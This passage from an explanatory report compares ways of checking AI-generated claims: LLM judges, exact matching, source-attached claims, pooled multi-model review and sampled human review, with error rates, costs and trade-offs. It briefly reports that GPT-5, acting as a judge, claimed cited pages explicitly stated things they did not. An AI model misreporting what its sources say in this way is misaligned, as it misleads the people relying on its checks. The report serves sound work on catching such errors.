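The judge's error rates can also depend on which model's work it checks. Fiedler measured 1 − a − m, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, when Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions. The value was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. A council that replaces the model writing its guides should therefore test the judge again, even if the judge hasn't changed.

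Choosing a judge also means choosing whether to tolerate more missed issues or more false alarms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares models' reviews of scientific papers with experts' judgments. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% but raised only 27% of the issues on the experts' list, while Claude Opus models raised 38% to 39% with a precision of 71% to 76%.

### Combining different checks

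A stricter threshold rejects more claims based on the same evidence. Adding a different kind of check can catch near-misses that the judge cannot detect.

| Check | Main cost | Errors it catches well | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | Setting up reliable reference data | Wrong numbers, dates and quotations, however small the error | Real numbers attached to the wrong thing, and omissions |
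| Claims that carry their sources | Extra work for the writing model | Invented claims, and errors copied from a summary | Claims whose source is on the right topic but doesn't support them |
| Judges from different model families | Reading all their objections | Errors that one model overlooks | Errors that are hard for every model, especially omissions |
| Human review | Minutes or hours per claim | Errors that require local knowledge or a judgment about harm | Plausible errors that the reviewer doesn't look up |

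Exact matching takes the fewest resources and is the only option that can catch small errors as easily as large ones, as long as it allows no tolerance for dates. It works best early in a pipeline, before other models have turned the figures into percentages and prose.

A simple text search can also check quotations. Most of Verma's wrong-page citations included a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words were nowhere on the cited page, so a text search would have flagged them. For about two thirds of all the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 claimed that the page explicitly stated something it didn't.

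Exact checks are only as reliable as the data they match against. In *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a program caught 67 of 68 planted broken citations and cross-references without a false alarm. But the full system, which also looked up references by title, produced 1,755 findings on 27 real papers. Claude Sonnet reviewed 379 of these and judged 60% to be false alarms and 14% to be real problems. The developers have since improved the matching. Even when a number matches, it may belong to something else, as with the misattributed results in AI-written papers.

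Attaching sources to claims makes matching possible. When the first model writes that the bridge opened in 1937, it would attach the archive page and the sentence it relied on, and later models would pass both along. A checker could then compare the guide with the archive and catch an error that entered through the summary. But Verma's models were given the exact page and still missed many citations that it didn't support. The attached sentence therefore helps most when a program first confirms that it appears on the page, and a judge then decides only whether it supports the claim.

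Checking with several models catches more errors than checking with one. In Litvak's test on ten psychology papers, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Nguyen and colleagues raised the catch rate from 71.6% to 83.3% by pooling six models.

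The models cost little to run. GPT-5.5 cost Litvak about $0.30 per paper, or 4 cents per error caught. Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing service, cost about $50 per paper, or $8.77 per error caught, although it caught more of the errors that the best model had missed than any other system did. Reading the output is the larger burden. The nine general-purpose model configurations in Litvak's results together made about 3,200 comments on the ten papers, or 320 per paper, including duplicates. Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were wrong.

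Having models vote instead of pooling their objections leaves less to read, but weak models can outvote strong ones. In *SciTrue* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims scored 72.2 when it combined its three strongest models and 66.2 when it combined all eight. A second model can also act as a separate critic or take part in a debate, provided the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors.

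Human reviewers should get the claims that automated checks can't settle, such as those that have no source or that the judges disagree on. They should also review claims that could do serious harm, even when those claims pass every check. Reviewers need the source for each claim and enough time to read it, because a person working from memory will miss many of the same plausible errors that the automated checks miss.

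Near-misses that every judge accepts don't look uncertain, so reviewing only uncertain claims will miss them. A random sample of accepted claims can reveal them. In the example above, the original judge accepts 9,659 claims, of which 55 are wrong, so a sample of 300 would contain one or two errors on average. If reviewers check 300 accepted claims against the archive and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the accepted claims are wrong.
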